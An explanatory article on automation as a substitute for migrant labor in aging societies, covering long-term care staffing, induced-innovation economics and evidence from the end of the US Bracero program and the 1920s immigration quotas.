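# Automation as an alternative to migration in aging societies, and the pressure it puts on AI deployment

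## What does it mean to use automation instead of migration?

Automation instead of migration is a policy proposal for countries with aging populations. When there are too few working-age people to do a job, the government supports machines that do part of it instead of admitting workers from abroad. People have argued for this on farms, in factories and on building sites, but much of the current debate is about the care of frail old people. Demand for that care rises as a population ages, and immigrants already provide a large part of it. Machines have also had far less success at bedsides and in bathrooms, where care takes place, than on assembly lines.

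### The work and who pays for it

Long-term care is help with daily living for people who cannot manage alone. *The long-term care sector* (Cantalupi, D'Occhio and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Labour Authority, uses the European Union's definition, which covers personal care (bathing, dressing, eating, getting out of bed, using the toilet) and tasks of independent living such as cooking, shopping and handling money. Some people also need permanent nursing.

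A care worker is a paid aide or assistant, other than a nurse, who gives this help by hand in a nursing home, a day center or the person's own home. In 2020 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that aides made up over 70% of the long-term care workforce and nurses the rest. In more than two-thirds of its member countries, aides also monitor people's health, talk to families and professionals, and manage cases. If a machine took over one of these tasks, a person would still have to do the others.

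Families provide most care for older people without pay. In 19 countries that the OECD compared, about 60% of older people receiving care got it only from relatives and friends. The OECD expects this unpaid care to decline because families are getting smaller, children live further away and more women have jobs.

Paid care for severe needs costs more than most older people's income, so governments cover most of it. The OECD estimates that home care for someone with severe needs costs 292% of older people's median income, on average across 22 countries and regions, and institutional care 211%. OECD countries spent 1.8% of GDP on long-term care in 2023, four-fifths of it public money, with totals ranging from under 0.5% in Greece to 4.1% in the Netherlands. In Finland, home care for severe needs would cost 754% of older people's median income, but the public scheme pays 97% of the cost, leaving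 a bill equal to 22% of that income. An OECD working paper, *Future long‑term care expenditure trajectories across OECD countries*, projects that public spending will almost double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP.

A government that funds most care also largely decides what employers can afford to pay. A shortage of care workers means that posts stay unfilled at the wage employers offer or can afford. In most markets, such a shortage would push wages up until it ended, but in care it has lasted for years alongside low pay. *Beyond Applause?*, a 2023 OECD study of working conditions in the sector, describes this as a paradox and gives unpaid family care as one reason, since relatives can stand in for paid staff. Other reasons differ by country. England's vacancy rate in adult social care fell to 6.2% in 2025/26, the lowest in a decade (Peart, 2026, *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but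 challenges ahead*). That was still around three times the rate in the wider economy and left about 96,000 posts empty on any given day.

### How many care workers countries have, and how many they will need

In 2023, OECD countries had an average of 5 long-term care workers, including nurses, for every 100 people aged 65 and over, the same average the OECD found in 2013. Norway had 13.0 and Greece had 0.2. The ratio fell over the decade in the United States, Denmark, Estonia and Belgium.

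A flat ratio doesn't capture all of the strain, because the older population is also aging and the need for help rises steeply late in life. The OECD projects that the share of the population aged 65 and over will rise from 18.5% in 2023 to 26.4% in 2050, while the share aged 80 and over will nearly double, from 4.9% to 9.6%. In Korea, the share aged 80 and over is projected to rise from 4.4% to 16.5%.

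News reports often repeat that rich countries will need 60% more care workers by 2040. The figure comes from a 2020 OECD study, which put the increase at 13.5 million workers. (One sentence in the study says the workforce will more than double, which contradicts its headline figure and chart.) The OECD calculated how many workers each country would have to add to keep the same number of carers per older person as in 2016. The required increase ranges from 4% in Bulgaria to at least 100% in Luxembourg and Korea. These estimates hold care at its existing level, which was already low in many places. *Beyond Applause?* found that before the pandemic, only half of Europeans over 65 with severe limitations received any formal care, and a quarter received no care at all, from professionals or family.

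A newer estimate in the same 2023 study measures care jobs as a share of all jobs. That share would have to grow by about 32% within a decade, or by 27% if productivity in care rose strongly. Population aging alone accounts for 22%, according to Lis, writing for the OECD. Part of the rest comes from rising incomes, which lead people to want more care, and part from the Baumol effect, in which care takes up a growing share of the workforce because output per worker grows more slowly there than elsewhere. Advocates of automation hope above all to weaken this effect.

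### Who does the work now

In the United States, immigrants made up 30% of direct care workers (home health aides, personal care aides and nursing assistants) in 2024, compared with 18% of all adult workers. *Who Are Direct Care Workers* (2026), an analysis of census data by the American health policy organization KFF, puts the share at 33% in home care and 25% in nursing facilities. Across states, it ranges from zero in Wyoming to 60% in New York. In Sweden, about four in ten long-term care workers were born abroad, according to the OECD. The workforce body Skills for Care estimates that workers without British nationality held nearly 30% of adult social care jobs in England in 2024/25, as reported by Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service.

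The American and Swedish shares count people by country of birth, while the English share counts them by citizenship and so leaves out immigrants who have become citizens. That group can be large. In the United States, over 500,000 of the roughly 820,000 immigrant care workers in 2023 were naturalized, according to KFF's *What Role Do Immigrants Play in The Direct Long-Term Care Workforce?*. The same difference in counting helps explain why Cantalupi and colleagues find that 14% of the EU's long-term care workers are foreign citizens, while the OECD finds that 21% of those in 26 European countries were born abroad.

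The direction is the same on either measure. The OECD's European figure was 14% in 2014. In Germany, foreign nationals account for all the growth in nursing and care employment since 2022, hospitals included, according to the federal employment agency's report *Arbeitsmarktsituation in Pflegeberufen*. So in most of these countries, using automation "instead of migration" would mean slowing or reversing a flow of workers that care already depends on, rather than declining to start one.

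### The choices a government has

A government short of care workers can admit migrants, raise pay, rely more on families, ration care or automate. Higher pay should help up to a point. In the OECD's 2020 comparison, the median long-term care worker earned €9 an hour, while people in the same occupations in hospitals earned €14. But workers who move into care leave gaps in other sectors, and Lis expects the working-age population to shrink by more than 10% over a decade in Germany, Italy, Korea and several other countries. Rationing, which policy papers seldom call by that name, takes the form of waiting lists, which the OECD reports in France and in parts of southern and central Europe.

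Most governments combine several of these approaches, including automation and migration, which are supposedly alternatives. Japan has put more than $300 million into care robots since the 2010s and has also widened its immigration routes, without much publicity. In Japanese policy, "care robot" means a device that assists care, such as a lifting aid, bed sensor or communication device, and most of these devices do not look like robots.

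In practice, automating care means letting each worker look after more people. The OECD's 2020 study includes a hopeful scenario in which technology and better-organized work halve the increase in care staff that countries need, from 60% to 30%. Each worker would then look after about 23% more people (1.6 divided by 1.3). The OECD assumed, rather than observed, that this gain was possible without lowering quality. Even in this scenario, countries would need 30% more care workers.

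The case against relying on migration starts with how much would be needed. The Migration Policy Institute, a research organization in Washington, cites an OECD simulation in its brief *Population Aging Is Here. Immigration Can Offer Half an Answer*. The simulation found that holding the ratio of retirees to workers steady through migration alone would require the combined population of OECD countries to grow by 75% by 2050. The institute considers this unrealistic and politically unacceptable.

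The OECD expects the number of people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64 to rise from 33 to 52 by 2050, according to Catalan News' *Spain to see second-largest surge in pensioners among OECD countries* (2025). By a rough calculation, keeping the ratio at 33 would take about 158 people of working age for every 100 the country would otherwise have. In Korea, where the ratio is expected to rise from 29 to 74, it would take about 255. The number of migrants needed also keeps rising, because migrants bring or have children and grow old themselves.

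The calculation is sound, but it concerns pensions and taxes across a whole economy. Staffing elder care is a far smaller problem. OECD countries have about 1.4 billion inhabitants, so 75% more would be roughly a billion people, whereas the 13.5 million extra care workers in the 2020 estimate equal about 1% of the population. The number of recruits needed would be higher, because that estimate covers only growth. It leaves out replacements for the over 40% of the EU's long-term care workers who are already 50 or older, and for migrants who move on to better-paid jobs. Still, someone can accept that immigration cannot undo population aging and think that it could staff nursing homes.

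### West Germany and Japan

The idea of choosing between migrants and machines is older than care robots. Its best-known illustration compares West Germany, which recruited foreign "guest workers" for its factories during the postwar boom, with Japan, which bought industrial robots instead. Mark Krikorian, an American campaigner for lower immigration, used it in a 2008 book, and Open Borders, a website that promotes free migration, reproduces the passage to dispute it. Krikorian quotes two migration scholars, who quote unnamed economists as saying that "Japan [was] getting robots while Germany [got] Turks."

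The contrast is broadly right as a description of migration policy. West Germany signed recruitment agreements with Italy in 1955, Turkey in 1961 and Yugoslavia in 1968, and millions of workers came. Japan industrialized over the same years with very little foreign labor, drawing heavily on people leaving its own countryside. It later became the world's leading user of industrial robots.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that migration holds back automation. West Germany stopped recruiting in 1973, and industrial robots spread through factories mainly after that, so the guest workers of the 1960s can hardly have kept out robots that few firms anywhere were buying. They may have slowed simpler kinds of mechanization, which is what the economists in the quotation seem to have meant. Germany later became one of the most heavily robotized manufacturing countries in the world, with a large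 immigrant population. The two countries also differed in much else, including their banks and export industries, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

The lesson from car plants also applies poorly to care work. Krikorian reported that Toyota planned to sell household robots by 2010 and expected them to become one of its major businesses, which did not happen. Reason's *Peter Suderman on Robots, Immigration, and Japan's Elder Care Conundrum* recounts that in 2013 the Japanese government announced subsidies of more than $20 million a year for research into affordable nursing-home robots, at a time when the law kept nearly all foreign workers out of elder care. Japan now expects to be short of almost a million health and care workers by 2040, according to the Migration Policy Institute.

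### From migration limits to machines at the bedside

For the proposal to work in elder care, several things have to happen, each depending on the one before. A limit on migration has to make labor scarcer, meaning the supply of workers falls relative to other inputs, whether or not wages rise. The limit may not do this if local workers take the jobs. Nursing homes and home-care agencies then have to respond by buying machines, although they could instead close beds, pay more or run with fewer staff. The machines have to take real work off the remaining staff, and residents have to be at least as safe and well looked after as they would have been with more staff.

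A shortage of care workers may also unintentionally lower the standard a device has to meet, because that standard depends on the care a person would get without it. A bed sensor that misses some falls is a poor substitute for a full staff, but it looks like an improvement when the alternative is one aide for a whole floor at night, or nobody. A manager then has a reason to install it before anyone has tested it in a working nursing home with the number of staff the manager plans to keep. As the shortage worsens, that reason becomes stronger, and fewer staff are left to notice the sensor's mistakes.

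## Why would a shortage of workers lead to more automation?

The argument for using machines in place of migrants rests on the old economic idea that when an input becomes expensive, people look for ways to use less of it. John Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, called a change in the relative prices of labor and capital "a spur to invention." Economists now use the term "induced innovation" for inventing or adopting technology in response to an input's scarcity or cost.

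Hicks thought an economy could adjust to an expensive input by producing more of the goods that need little of it. Firms could also adopt methods they knew about but had never found profitable, or inventors could search for new ones. He expected most of the resulting inventions to save labor, because capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for several centuries.

In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturing mechanized faster than British manufacturing in the 19th century because American labor was scarce. Land was plentiful, so workers could earn a good living on farms, and factory owners had to pay more to attract them. British engineers who toured the United States in the 1850s had said much the same.

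Peter Temin, another economist, objected in 1966 that interest rates were also higher in the United States. Labor was expensive but capital was even more so, so American factories should have used fewer machines overall. James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, found that the visiting engineers had admired only a few industries, such as guns, clocks and furniture. These made up 7% of manufacturing output in 1849 and relied on skilled workers, who earned an average of $329 a year, against $237 in the rest of manufacturing. Machines could replace skilled labor there, and they worked well with America's cheap natural resources. James and Skinner conclude that in the remaining 93%, American factories used less capital per worker than British ones. So even in Habakkuk's own example, scarce labor led to machines only where a machine could do the work and the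 other costs were low enough.

### When scarcity encourages machines and when it discourages them

A shortage of workers also makes some machines less attractive, because there are fewer people to use them and employers have less profit to spend on them. In most standard models of economic growth, this effect is the stronger one, so scarce labor slows technological progress. Acemoglu (2010) worked out when each effect is stronger in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*

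Let F(L, T) be the output that an economy gets from labor L and technology T, with all other inputs held constant, and let C(T) be the cost of the technology. The suppliers of technology choose T to make F(L, T) − C(T) as large as possible. They keep adding technology until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. If the supply of labor then changes, the best choice of T changes by

dT/dL = F_LT / (C″ − F_TT)

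The denominator is positive because each additional unit of technology costs more and brings in less than the one before. The sign therefore depends on F_LT, the effect of technology on the marginal product of labor, which is the output that one more hour of work adds. A fall in L raises T if F_LT is negative, meaning that technology lowers the marginal product of labor, and lowers T if F_LT is positive.

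A bed sensor that replaces night rounds is an example of the first case. An extra aide on the night shift can check more rooms for people who have fallen or left their beds, but adds less when sensor alarms cover most of those checks. The sensor is labor-saving in Acemoglu's sense because it lowers the value of one more hour of labor in the task. (Hicks used the term more loosely, for any invention that favors capital over labor, even if it makes both more productive.) The sensor is more worthwhile when aides are scarce.

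A shortage of workers can also discourage a nursing home from buying a lifting aid. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hoist costs $4,000 a year and makes each hour of an aide's work worth $1 more. If the home's aides work 5,000 hours a year with the hoist, the home gains $5,000, so the hoist is worth buying. If the home loses staff, closes some beds and is left with 3,500 hours, the gain falls to $3,500, which is less than the hoist costs.

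Whether a device saves labor or makes extra workers more valuable depends on where people use it. A home with a fixed number of residents needs only so many lifts each day, so a hoist that speeds them up leaves less for an extra aide to do. Where many people are waiting for care, aides can use the freed time to care for them, and an extra aide is worth more than before.

Acemoglu's formulas for this kind of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do, depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If doubling both labor and capital doubles output, the technology saves labor only when the elasticity is smaller than capital's share of the combined income of labor and capital. In a sector where wages take 80% of that income, the elasticity would have to be below 0.2. Long-term care spends most of its money on wages, so a shortage of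 workers will often discourage devices that make aides more productive.

A fall sensor can alert staff that someone has fallen, but an aide still has to help the person up. The sensor may become more valuable when the number of aides at night drops from three to two, but it is of little use if nobody is free to answer the alarm.

### Buying machines and inventing them

A worker shortage affects the adoption of existing machines differently from the invention of new ones. A nursing home manager who can't find night staff can order a sensor this month. A company deciding whether to develop a better sensor has to consider all its future customers, many of them abroad, so a migration limit in one small country has little effect on its decision.

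*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) separates the two by looking at patents, whereas earlier studies looked at the machines that farms used. Its examples also illustrate Acemoglu's condition. A tomato harvester doesn't increase the crop from a given field, but it lets the farm pick the crop with fewer workers. A new fertilizer increases the crop however many workers there are, so a shortage of workers gives inventors less reason to develop it.

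More machines are also not necessarily a sign of progress. Acemoglu shows that when competing firms choose among existing technologies, a small change in technology caused by scarcity adds nothing to output after costs, because the firms had already picked the technology that suited them best. A nursing home that installs sensors because it has lost staff is adapting to a worse situation.

A shortage of workers can produce a real advance when there was too little technology to begin with. There can be too little because firms learn from one another's machines without paying, or because inventors receive only part of the benefit of their inventions. Hicks also described inventions that people found only because prices had changed, but that would have been profitable at the old prices if anyone had known about them. A care robot that even a fully staffed nursing home would want would be one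 of these, and supporters of automation need such a robot if residents are to end up better off.

### The decision in one nursing home

In an invented example, a sensor system costs $6,000 a year and replaces one hour of rounds every night, or 365 hours a year. It pays for itself if an hour of an aide's time is worth more than $16.44 ($6,000 / 365).

One nursing home has all the staff it needs and pays them $16 an hour. A sensor that saves 365 hours of work a year would cut its wage bill by $5,840 but cost $6,000, so the manager doesn't buy it. A second home offers the same $16 but can't fill its night post. An unfilled hour there can mean overtime for a tired colleague, an expensive agency worker, or a fall that nobody notices until morning. If the manager puts the cost of each unfilled hour at $25, the sensor is worth $9,125 a year, and the home buys it.

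Both homes pay the same wage, so wages alone give them no reason to behave differently. A home's behavior depends on the value of the hour of labor it can't buy, which economists call the hour's shadow price.

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models a similar decision in the US economy. A firm with an unfilled post installs a robot and stops recruiting if the robot costs less than its benefit minus the value of keeping the post open. Keeping a post open is worth more when the firm expects to fill it soon, so the robot has to be cheaper for the firm to choose it. Regular arrivals of migrant workers would therefore make automation less likely even if they had no effect on wages.

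Leduc and Liu also tried a version of their model in which firms automate jobs that people already hold, and it fitted US data from 1985 to 2018 much less well. In their model, robots are perfect substitutes for workers, which no care device is. They find that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position and holds wages down. If the same happened in care, machines would fill some gaps but reduce the pressure to raise pay, and higher pay might have filled others.

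The sensor's value also depends on how much time it saves. If false alarms keep sending aides back to the rooms and the sensor saves only 200 hours a year, the break-even value rises to $30 an hour, and the second manager, who expected it to save 365 hours, loses $1,000 a year.

### Why care differs from farms and factories

When farm workers become scarce, growers usually have to raise wages, and they can try to recover the money by charging more or by borrowing to buy machines. Hicks described how employers pass on higher wages through higher prices until customers stop buying. A nursing home that depends on public money can't raise its prices, because the government sets the fee, so a shortage mainly leaves posts unfilled. The manager then has a reason to automate, but the home has no extra income to pay for it.

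The way a government pays for care can matter as much as the amount. Until 1983, Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, repaid hospitals for whatever they spent on its patients. It then switched to a fixed payment per patient to cover labor and other operating costs, but kept reimbursing the cost of buildings and equipment. Medicare therefore no longer paid a hospital more for hiring another nurse, but still paid its share of a new machine. *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries* (Acemoglu and Finkelstein, 2008) found that hospitals with many Medicare patients cut labor and adopted more new medical technologies than hospitals with few, although many experts had expected the reform to slow the spread of expensive equipment.

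This only partly supports induced innovation, as Acemoglu and Finkelstein acknowledge, because the reform also changed what hospitals earned per patient. Hospitals also had plenty of advanced equipment to choose from, which nursing homes do not. But the finding does mean a government could push care providers toward machines, without any change in the number of workers, by paying for equipment separately from staff. A single fee that covers both removes that push.

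Access to capital is another obstacle. Suppose the sensor system in the example costs $20,000 and lasts five years. A small home that has to borrow at 15% would pay about $6,000 a year for it. A large chain that can borrow at 5% would pay about $4,600, which lowers the break-even value to $12.66 an hour, so it would buy the system even when fully staffed at $16. Cheap credit or a subsidy can therefore lead a home to automate, just as a shortage can. The homes with the worst shortages may also be the least able to borrow, much as Temin's American factories faced expensive labor and even more expensive capital.

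The hardest obstacle to automation is the nature of the work. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did when the composer wrote it. The musicians' pay still has to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they will leave for other jobs. Output per worker grows in factories but hardly at all in concert halls, so concerts become increasingly expensive relative to manufactured goods, a problem economists call Baumol's cost disease. The OECD includes this effect in its estimate of future care jobs because time with a person is a large part of what an aide provides, and bathing someone in half the time usually means bathing them worse.

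If output per factory worker and all wages grow 2% a year after inflation while care productivity stays flat, an hour of care will cost twice as much in manufactured goods after 35 years. Society can afford this because its factory workers also produce twice as much. But a care provider may not be able to if the public fee it receives rises only with consumer prices. After ten years, that fee would buy about 18% fewer hours of work at the going wage. The provider would then have to employ fewer people or let its pay fall behind other employers', and either way it would end up short of staff.

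Cost disease therefore strengthens the incentive to automate care every year, but it arises because care is hard to automate. Machines can still change the part of the job that isn't time with a resident, such as checks, records and fetching supplies. If they took over a fifth of an aide's working time completely, the aide could look after at most 25% more people. The OECD's hopeful scenario, with about 23% more people per worker, would need machines or better organization to free up almost a fifth of each worker's time.

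In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the whole economy in a similar way, as a collection of tasks of varying complexity, which computers can do up to a certain level. The tasks complement each other, so the ones that still need people limit how much the economy can produce. Korinek and Suh add that societies may keep people in some jobs that machines could do, such as those of priests and judges. Many people would probably say the same of parts of personal care.

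Automation in other industries could also affect care by freeing up workers. San argues that if plentiful labor discourages automation, AI that displaces workers will slow further automation. If pay and conditions in care were good enough to attract displaced office workers, they would reduce both the shortage and the incentive to buy machines.

### What else employers can do

Even when a machine would pay for itself, the employer may have a cheaper or easier option. One is to raise pay, which can go together with automation. In Acemoglu's model, a minimum wage above the market rate generally has the same effect on technology as a fall in the supply of labor. At a minimum wage of $17, the fully staffed home in the example would buy the sensor even if no migrants were turned away.

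Higher pay may also improve care directly. Ruffini (2020), in *Worker earnings service quality and firm profitability*, estimates that a 10% rise in the minimum wage would prevent at least 15,000 deaths among American nursing home residents. The homes covered the cost by raising their prices and attracting residents who could pay more. A home whose residents nearly all rely on public funding would be much less able to do that.

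Employers can also replace labor with something other than machines. Cawley, Grabowski and Hirth (2006) studied nearly every nursing home in the United States from 1991 to 2000 and found that where wages were higher, homes used more psychoactive drugs and the quality of care was lower. A sedated resident needs less watching, so by Acemoglu's definition the drug is a labor-saving technology. A factory's customers would notice a worse product and buy from someone else, but a resident with dementia can't easily complain or move, and the payer may not see the difference.

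Families can also take over some of the work. When a care home has no place or a home-care agency has no one to send, a daughter may cut her working hours to look after her father. Her lost earnings don't appear in any provider's accounts, so the shortage looks cheaper than it is and providers have less reason to invest in machines.

Finally, employers can produce less or produce something else. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) found that after the United States ended a farm labor program for Mexican seasonal workers in 1964, growers adopted machines for some crops and changed what they planted. A nursing home can similarly close beds, or admit people who need less help and turn away those who need two aides to get out of bed.

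## Did employers automate when migrant labor was cut off?

Governments seldom cut an industry off from a large group of workers quickly enough for economists to see how employers respond. The United States did so at the end of 1964, when it ended the Bracero program, under which Mexicans had come to work on American farms since 1942. The closure is a natural experiment, an outside event that helps economists separate cause from coincidence. Some states and crops had depended on Mexican workers and others had used hardly any, so economists can compare what happened to each afterwards.

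### The end of the Bracero program

"Bracero" is Spanish for a manual laborer. At the program's height in the mid-1950s, almost half a million braceros a year came to American farms on contracts of six weeks to six months. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage that growers had to offer them, and by 1964 the number coming had fallen to about 200,000. The Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964.

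Ending the bracero program was meant to raise pay and create jobs for American farm workers, and many people were certain it would. One sociologist told Congress that renewing the program amounted to repealing the law of supply and demand. But the official evidence was weak. According to Clemens and colleagues, the Labor Department commission that found harm to American workers relied on anecdotes about underpaid braceros and did not use the government's own farm wage data.

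Nobody had complete figures on how many braceros each state used, so Clemens and colleagues collected them from government archives. They measured each state's exposure by the share of Mexicans among its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. In the six most exposed states, which included California and Texas, that share was above 20%. They then compared wages before and after the program ended, using this equation:

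wage = state effect + quarter effect + γ × (Mexican share in 1955) × (0 before 1965, 1 from then on)

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as the amount of farmland, and the quarter effect accounts for nationwide changes. The coefficient γ then measures the extra change in wages in states that lost more of their workers. The method assumes that wages in exposed and unexposed states would otherwise have moved in parallel, and Clemens and colleagues found no significant divergence before the program ended.

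They also calculated how much farm wages should have risen in a state that lost 30% of its seasonal workers. Wages should have risen by about 12% if growers changed nothing else, and by about 3% if growers could buy more equipment of the kind they already used. If growers could also switch methods or crops, wages need not have risen at all. Clemens and colleagues' estimate of the actual effect in such a state works out to a fall of about 2.5%, with a margin of error from a fall of 6% to a rise of just over 1%. The true effect may have been zero, but a rise as large as 3% is unlikely.

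The unadjusted figures support the same conclusion. Average farm wages rose about 14% between 1964 and 1969 in states that had used braceros and about 21% in states that never had, according to *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a research summary from NBER, an American economics institute. Jobs for Americans did not increase. The average highly exposed state lost tens of thousands of Mexican workers, but the number of domestic seasonal workers there followed much the same path as in less exposed states.

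One objection is that illegal immigrants may have replaced the braceros, so that labor never became scarce. Levine (2004), in *Immigration*, a report for the US Congress, used this to explain why an earlier study had also found no change in wage trends. Clemens and colleagues found little sign of such replacement in the first years after the program ended. Official records show that over 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and border arrests of Mexicans did not rise substantially just after the program ended. Their wage result also holds for 1960 to 1970 alone. Their evidence against the objection is weaker for the 1970s, when illegal immigration was much larger.

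Congressional support for the bracero program collapsed in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros, while representatives of the states that used them most backed the program to the end. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that Congress ended the program because machines had already made braceros unnecessary and farm lobbies had stopped defending it.

### What growers did with fewer workers

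California's tomato growers used more braceros than any other group. Harvesting machines that roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought one. After 1964 they adopted the machines very quickly. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, where the change did not affect growers. Clemens and colleagues found similar though less conclusive evidence for cotton harvesting and for preparing sugar beet fields.

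In their model, a large loss of workers need not raise wages when growers already use both an old and a new method. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district has 1,000 acres of tomatoes. Picking by hand takes one worker for every two acres, and picking by machine takes one for every four. With 400 workers, growers can pick 600 acres by hand and 400 by machine. If 100 workers leave, growers can pick 200 acres by hand and 800 by machine, and still harvest the whole crop. Each remaining worker covers as much land as before with either method, so an hour of work is worth the same to growers and they have no reason to pay more. Wages would start to rise only if fewer than 250 workers remained, too few to pick every acre even by machine.

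For asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, citrus and melons, growers had no comparable machine. The model predicts that wages for these crops can rise, but only until planting something else or leaving the land empty becomes more profitable. Output figures fit this prediction. Tomato and cotton production dipped briefly after 1964, and sugar beet production, where the new machinery did only part of the job, fell further and for longer. Five of the six important bracero crops that growers could not mechanize quickly had large, lasting declines in production relative to states that had used fewer braceros.

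Some crops that lacked a suitable machine could gain one within a few years. Clemens and colleagues count cucumbers among the crops without one, but Michigan growers of pickling cucumbers soon had one. Their acreage fell slightly in 1965 and 1966 and recovered in 1967. In a doctoral thesis on the industry, Mason attributed the recovery to a mechanical harvester, whose use had doubled every year since 1964.

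### The case that wages rose

Older research had found that American workers gained. The largest estimates come from Donald Wise, who studied California winter melons and strawberries, which required constant stooping and could not yet be picked by machine. Levine reports that Wise estimated that without braceros, melon workers' wages would have been 67% higher and the number of domestic workers 261% higher. For strawberries, the estimates were 12% and 51%.

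*Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response*, a Working Immigrants blog post on this research, reports more of the melon estimates. Without the program, growers would have cut acreage by 26% and output by 23%, total employment would have fallen by 22%, and prices would have risen by only 6%. Together these figures imply that, while the program ran, about 22 of every 100 melon workers were domestic and 78 were braceros. Without it, there would have been 78 workers, all domestic. By Wise's estimate, then, Americans would have taken about 56 of the braceros' 78 jobs, and the other 22 would have disappeared.

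This is a much better outcome for local workers than the one Clemens and colleagues found. But Wise simulated what wages and employment would have been without braceros while the program was still running, rather than measuring what happened after 1964. His results depend on how strongly he assumed or estimated that workers and growers respond to pay. Levine reports that Wise estimated a 1% rise in wages brought 2.7% more domestic workers into melons and 3.4% more into strawberries, which are strong responses for jobs that growers said Americans would not do.

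Both findings can be partly right. Clemens and colleagues measured average farm wages in each state, so a large rise for a few thousand melon pickers might not show up in their average. Their model allows for higher wages in crops without machines. But most of these crops shrank considerably, which suggests that growers soon preferred planting less to paying more. Wise's figures are best read as an estimate of what might happen in a small crop with no machine and consumers willing to pay a little extra.

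Levine also relied on Morgan and Gardner, who estimated that in seven states the program had cost other farm workers 6% to 7% of total farm wages, or about $139 million a year in 1977 dollars. They compared wages during the program with wages afterwards but did not compare the seven states with states that had no braceros. Farm wages were rising nationwide, so their method would have shown a gain after 1964 even if the program had had no effect.

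### New inventions and poorer farms

Growers who bought a tomato harvester in 1965 were adopting an existing machine. To find out whether labor scarcity also led to new machines, San collected 2,563 US patents for harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. He assigned each patent to whichever of 16 crops its text mentioned first. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labor in 1964 ranged from 55% for lettuce to 2% for tobacco.

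After the program ended, inventors filed more patents for the crops that had depended most on foreign workers. Each additional percentage point of foreign labor in 1964 went with about 3.3% more patents a year, compared with the other crops. San's estimate comes from a model of the logarithm of expected patents, so larger differences in exposure compound. For a crop 16.4 points more exposed (one standard deviation), the increase is

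exp(3.258 × 0.164) − 1 = 0.707

or 71%, which is almost three extra patents a year on an average of about four. When San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, the effect of one percentage point was 2.3%.

The increase appeared right after 1964, peaked after three or four years and lasted at least 15 years. San infers from its speed that some inventors already had nearly finished designs, and from its persistence that the labor shortage also led to new ones. Inventors concentrated on harvesting, which used the most labor, about half of all working hours. Harvesting patents rose clearly with a crop's exposure to the cutoff, but San found no clear change in patents for working the soil or cultivating plants.

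Crops that used many braceros may have been about to see more inventions anyway. San checked this by predicting each crop's use of foreign workers from how close its growing areas were to Mexico and how many people of Mexican origin had lived there in 1940. Neither factor's effect on invention should have changed after 1964 except through the loss of braceros. The resulting estimates were about as large as the original ones or larger.

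Sixteen crops is a small sample, though, and a patent does not guarantee a working machine. San's totals work out to about 65 patents a year for the 16 crops before 1965 and about 69 a year afterwards. Scarcity therefore had a large effect on which crops inventors worked on and probably a much smaller one on the total number of inventions. Lettuce was the most exposed crop, yet workers still cut most American lettuce by hand more than sixty years after the last braceros left.

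The new technology did not make up for the lost workers. San used farmland values to measure how profitable people expected farming to be, since buyers pay more for land that earns more. After 1964, land in counties that grew exposed crops lost value relative to land in other counties, and the loss remained in 1982. This happened only in states that had used braceros.

Growers' land lost value, when it should eventually have gained value if cheap labor had kept them from using machines that would have paid off anyway. Clemens and colleagues' evidence suggests that American farm workers did not gain either. San did not measure whether food became cheaper or whether other industries benefited from the inventions, so the country as a whole could still have gained overall.

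### Earlier cutoffs: the 1920s quotas and the Mississippi flood

The Bracero program covered one industry, but in 1921 and 1924 the United States passed laws that restricted immigration across the whole economy. They set a quota for each European country, and the quotas favored northern and western Europe. Nearly six million people came from southern and eastern Europe and other highly restricted countries between 1902 and 1910. After the quotas, fewer than a million came in a decade.

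*The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2023) compares 460 local labor markets across the country by how many of their residents in 1900 came from restricted countries. Immigrants tend to settle near people from their own country, so the quotas could be expected to reduce arrivals far more in an area with many Italians than in one with equally many Germans. As a check, the paper repeats part of the analysis as if the border had closed around 1900, when Congress had nearly introduced a literacy test for immigrants. Areas that the quotas later affected showed no drop in immigration at that earlier date.

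Employers responded differently in cities, on farms and in mines. In cities, new workers replaced the missing Europeans about one for one. Some were Americans who moved from elsewhere, and others came from Mexico and Canada, which the quotas did not cover. Urban employers as a group therefore had about as many workers as before and no new reason to automate. Farmers lost workers, and they invested in equipment and shifted away from labor-intensive crops. Mines also lost workers, but they had no adequate machines to replace them until the 1940s, and they cut both their workforce and their equipment.

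As with the Bracero program, American-born workers in the affected areas did not benefit compared with those elsewhere. Abramitzky and colleagues predicted income from people's occupations and other characteristics, so they could have missed changes in pay within the same job. They also caution that their estimates show relative gains and losses, because workers and money can move between areas.

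Other economists found that the quotas had the side effect of reducing scientific discovery and patenting in the United States, since some of the people they kept out would have been inventors. The end of the Bracero program did not have this effect. Braceros came for a season to pick crops, not to settle as consumers, citizens and potential inventors, and San considers their case a cleaner test for that reason. A limit on care visas is more like the Bracero case, while a general cut in immigration is more like the quotas.

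In 1927 the Mississippi River flooded large parts of the American South, and many Black farm workers left the area. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014) found that planters responded by investing in machinery and other farm capital. San notes that they, too, found a fall in land values. Unlike an immigration law, a flood also damages fields and buildings that owners then have to replace. But planters responded the same way to losing workers who were already in the country, which makes it less likely that the farm results depend on something peculiar to Mexican migration.

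### Factories

Evidence from factories is more relevant to the modern debate about robots. Ethan Lewis, who also worked on the Bracero study, found in 2011 that American cities that received more low-skilled workers were slower to adopt computer-controlled machine tools and other factory automation in the early 1990s.

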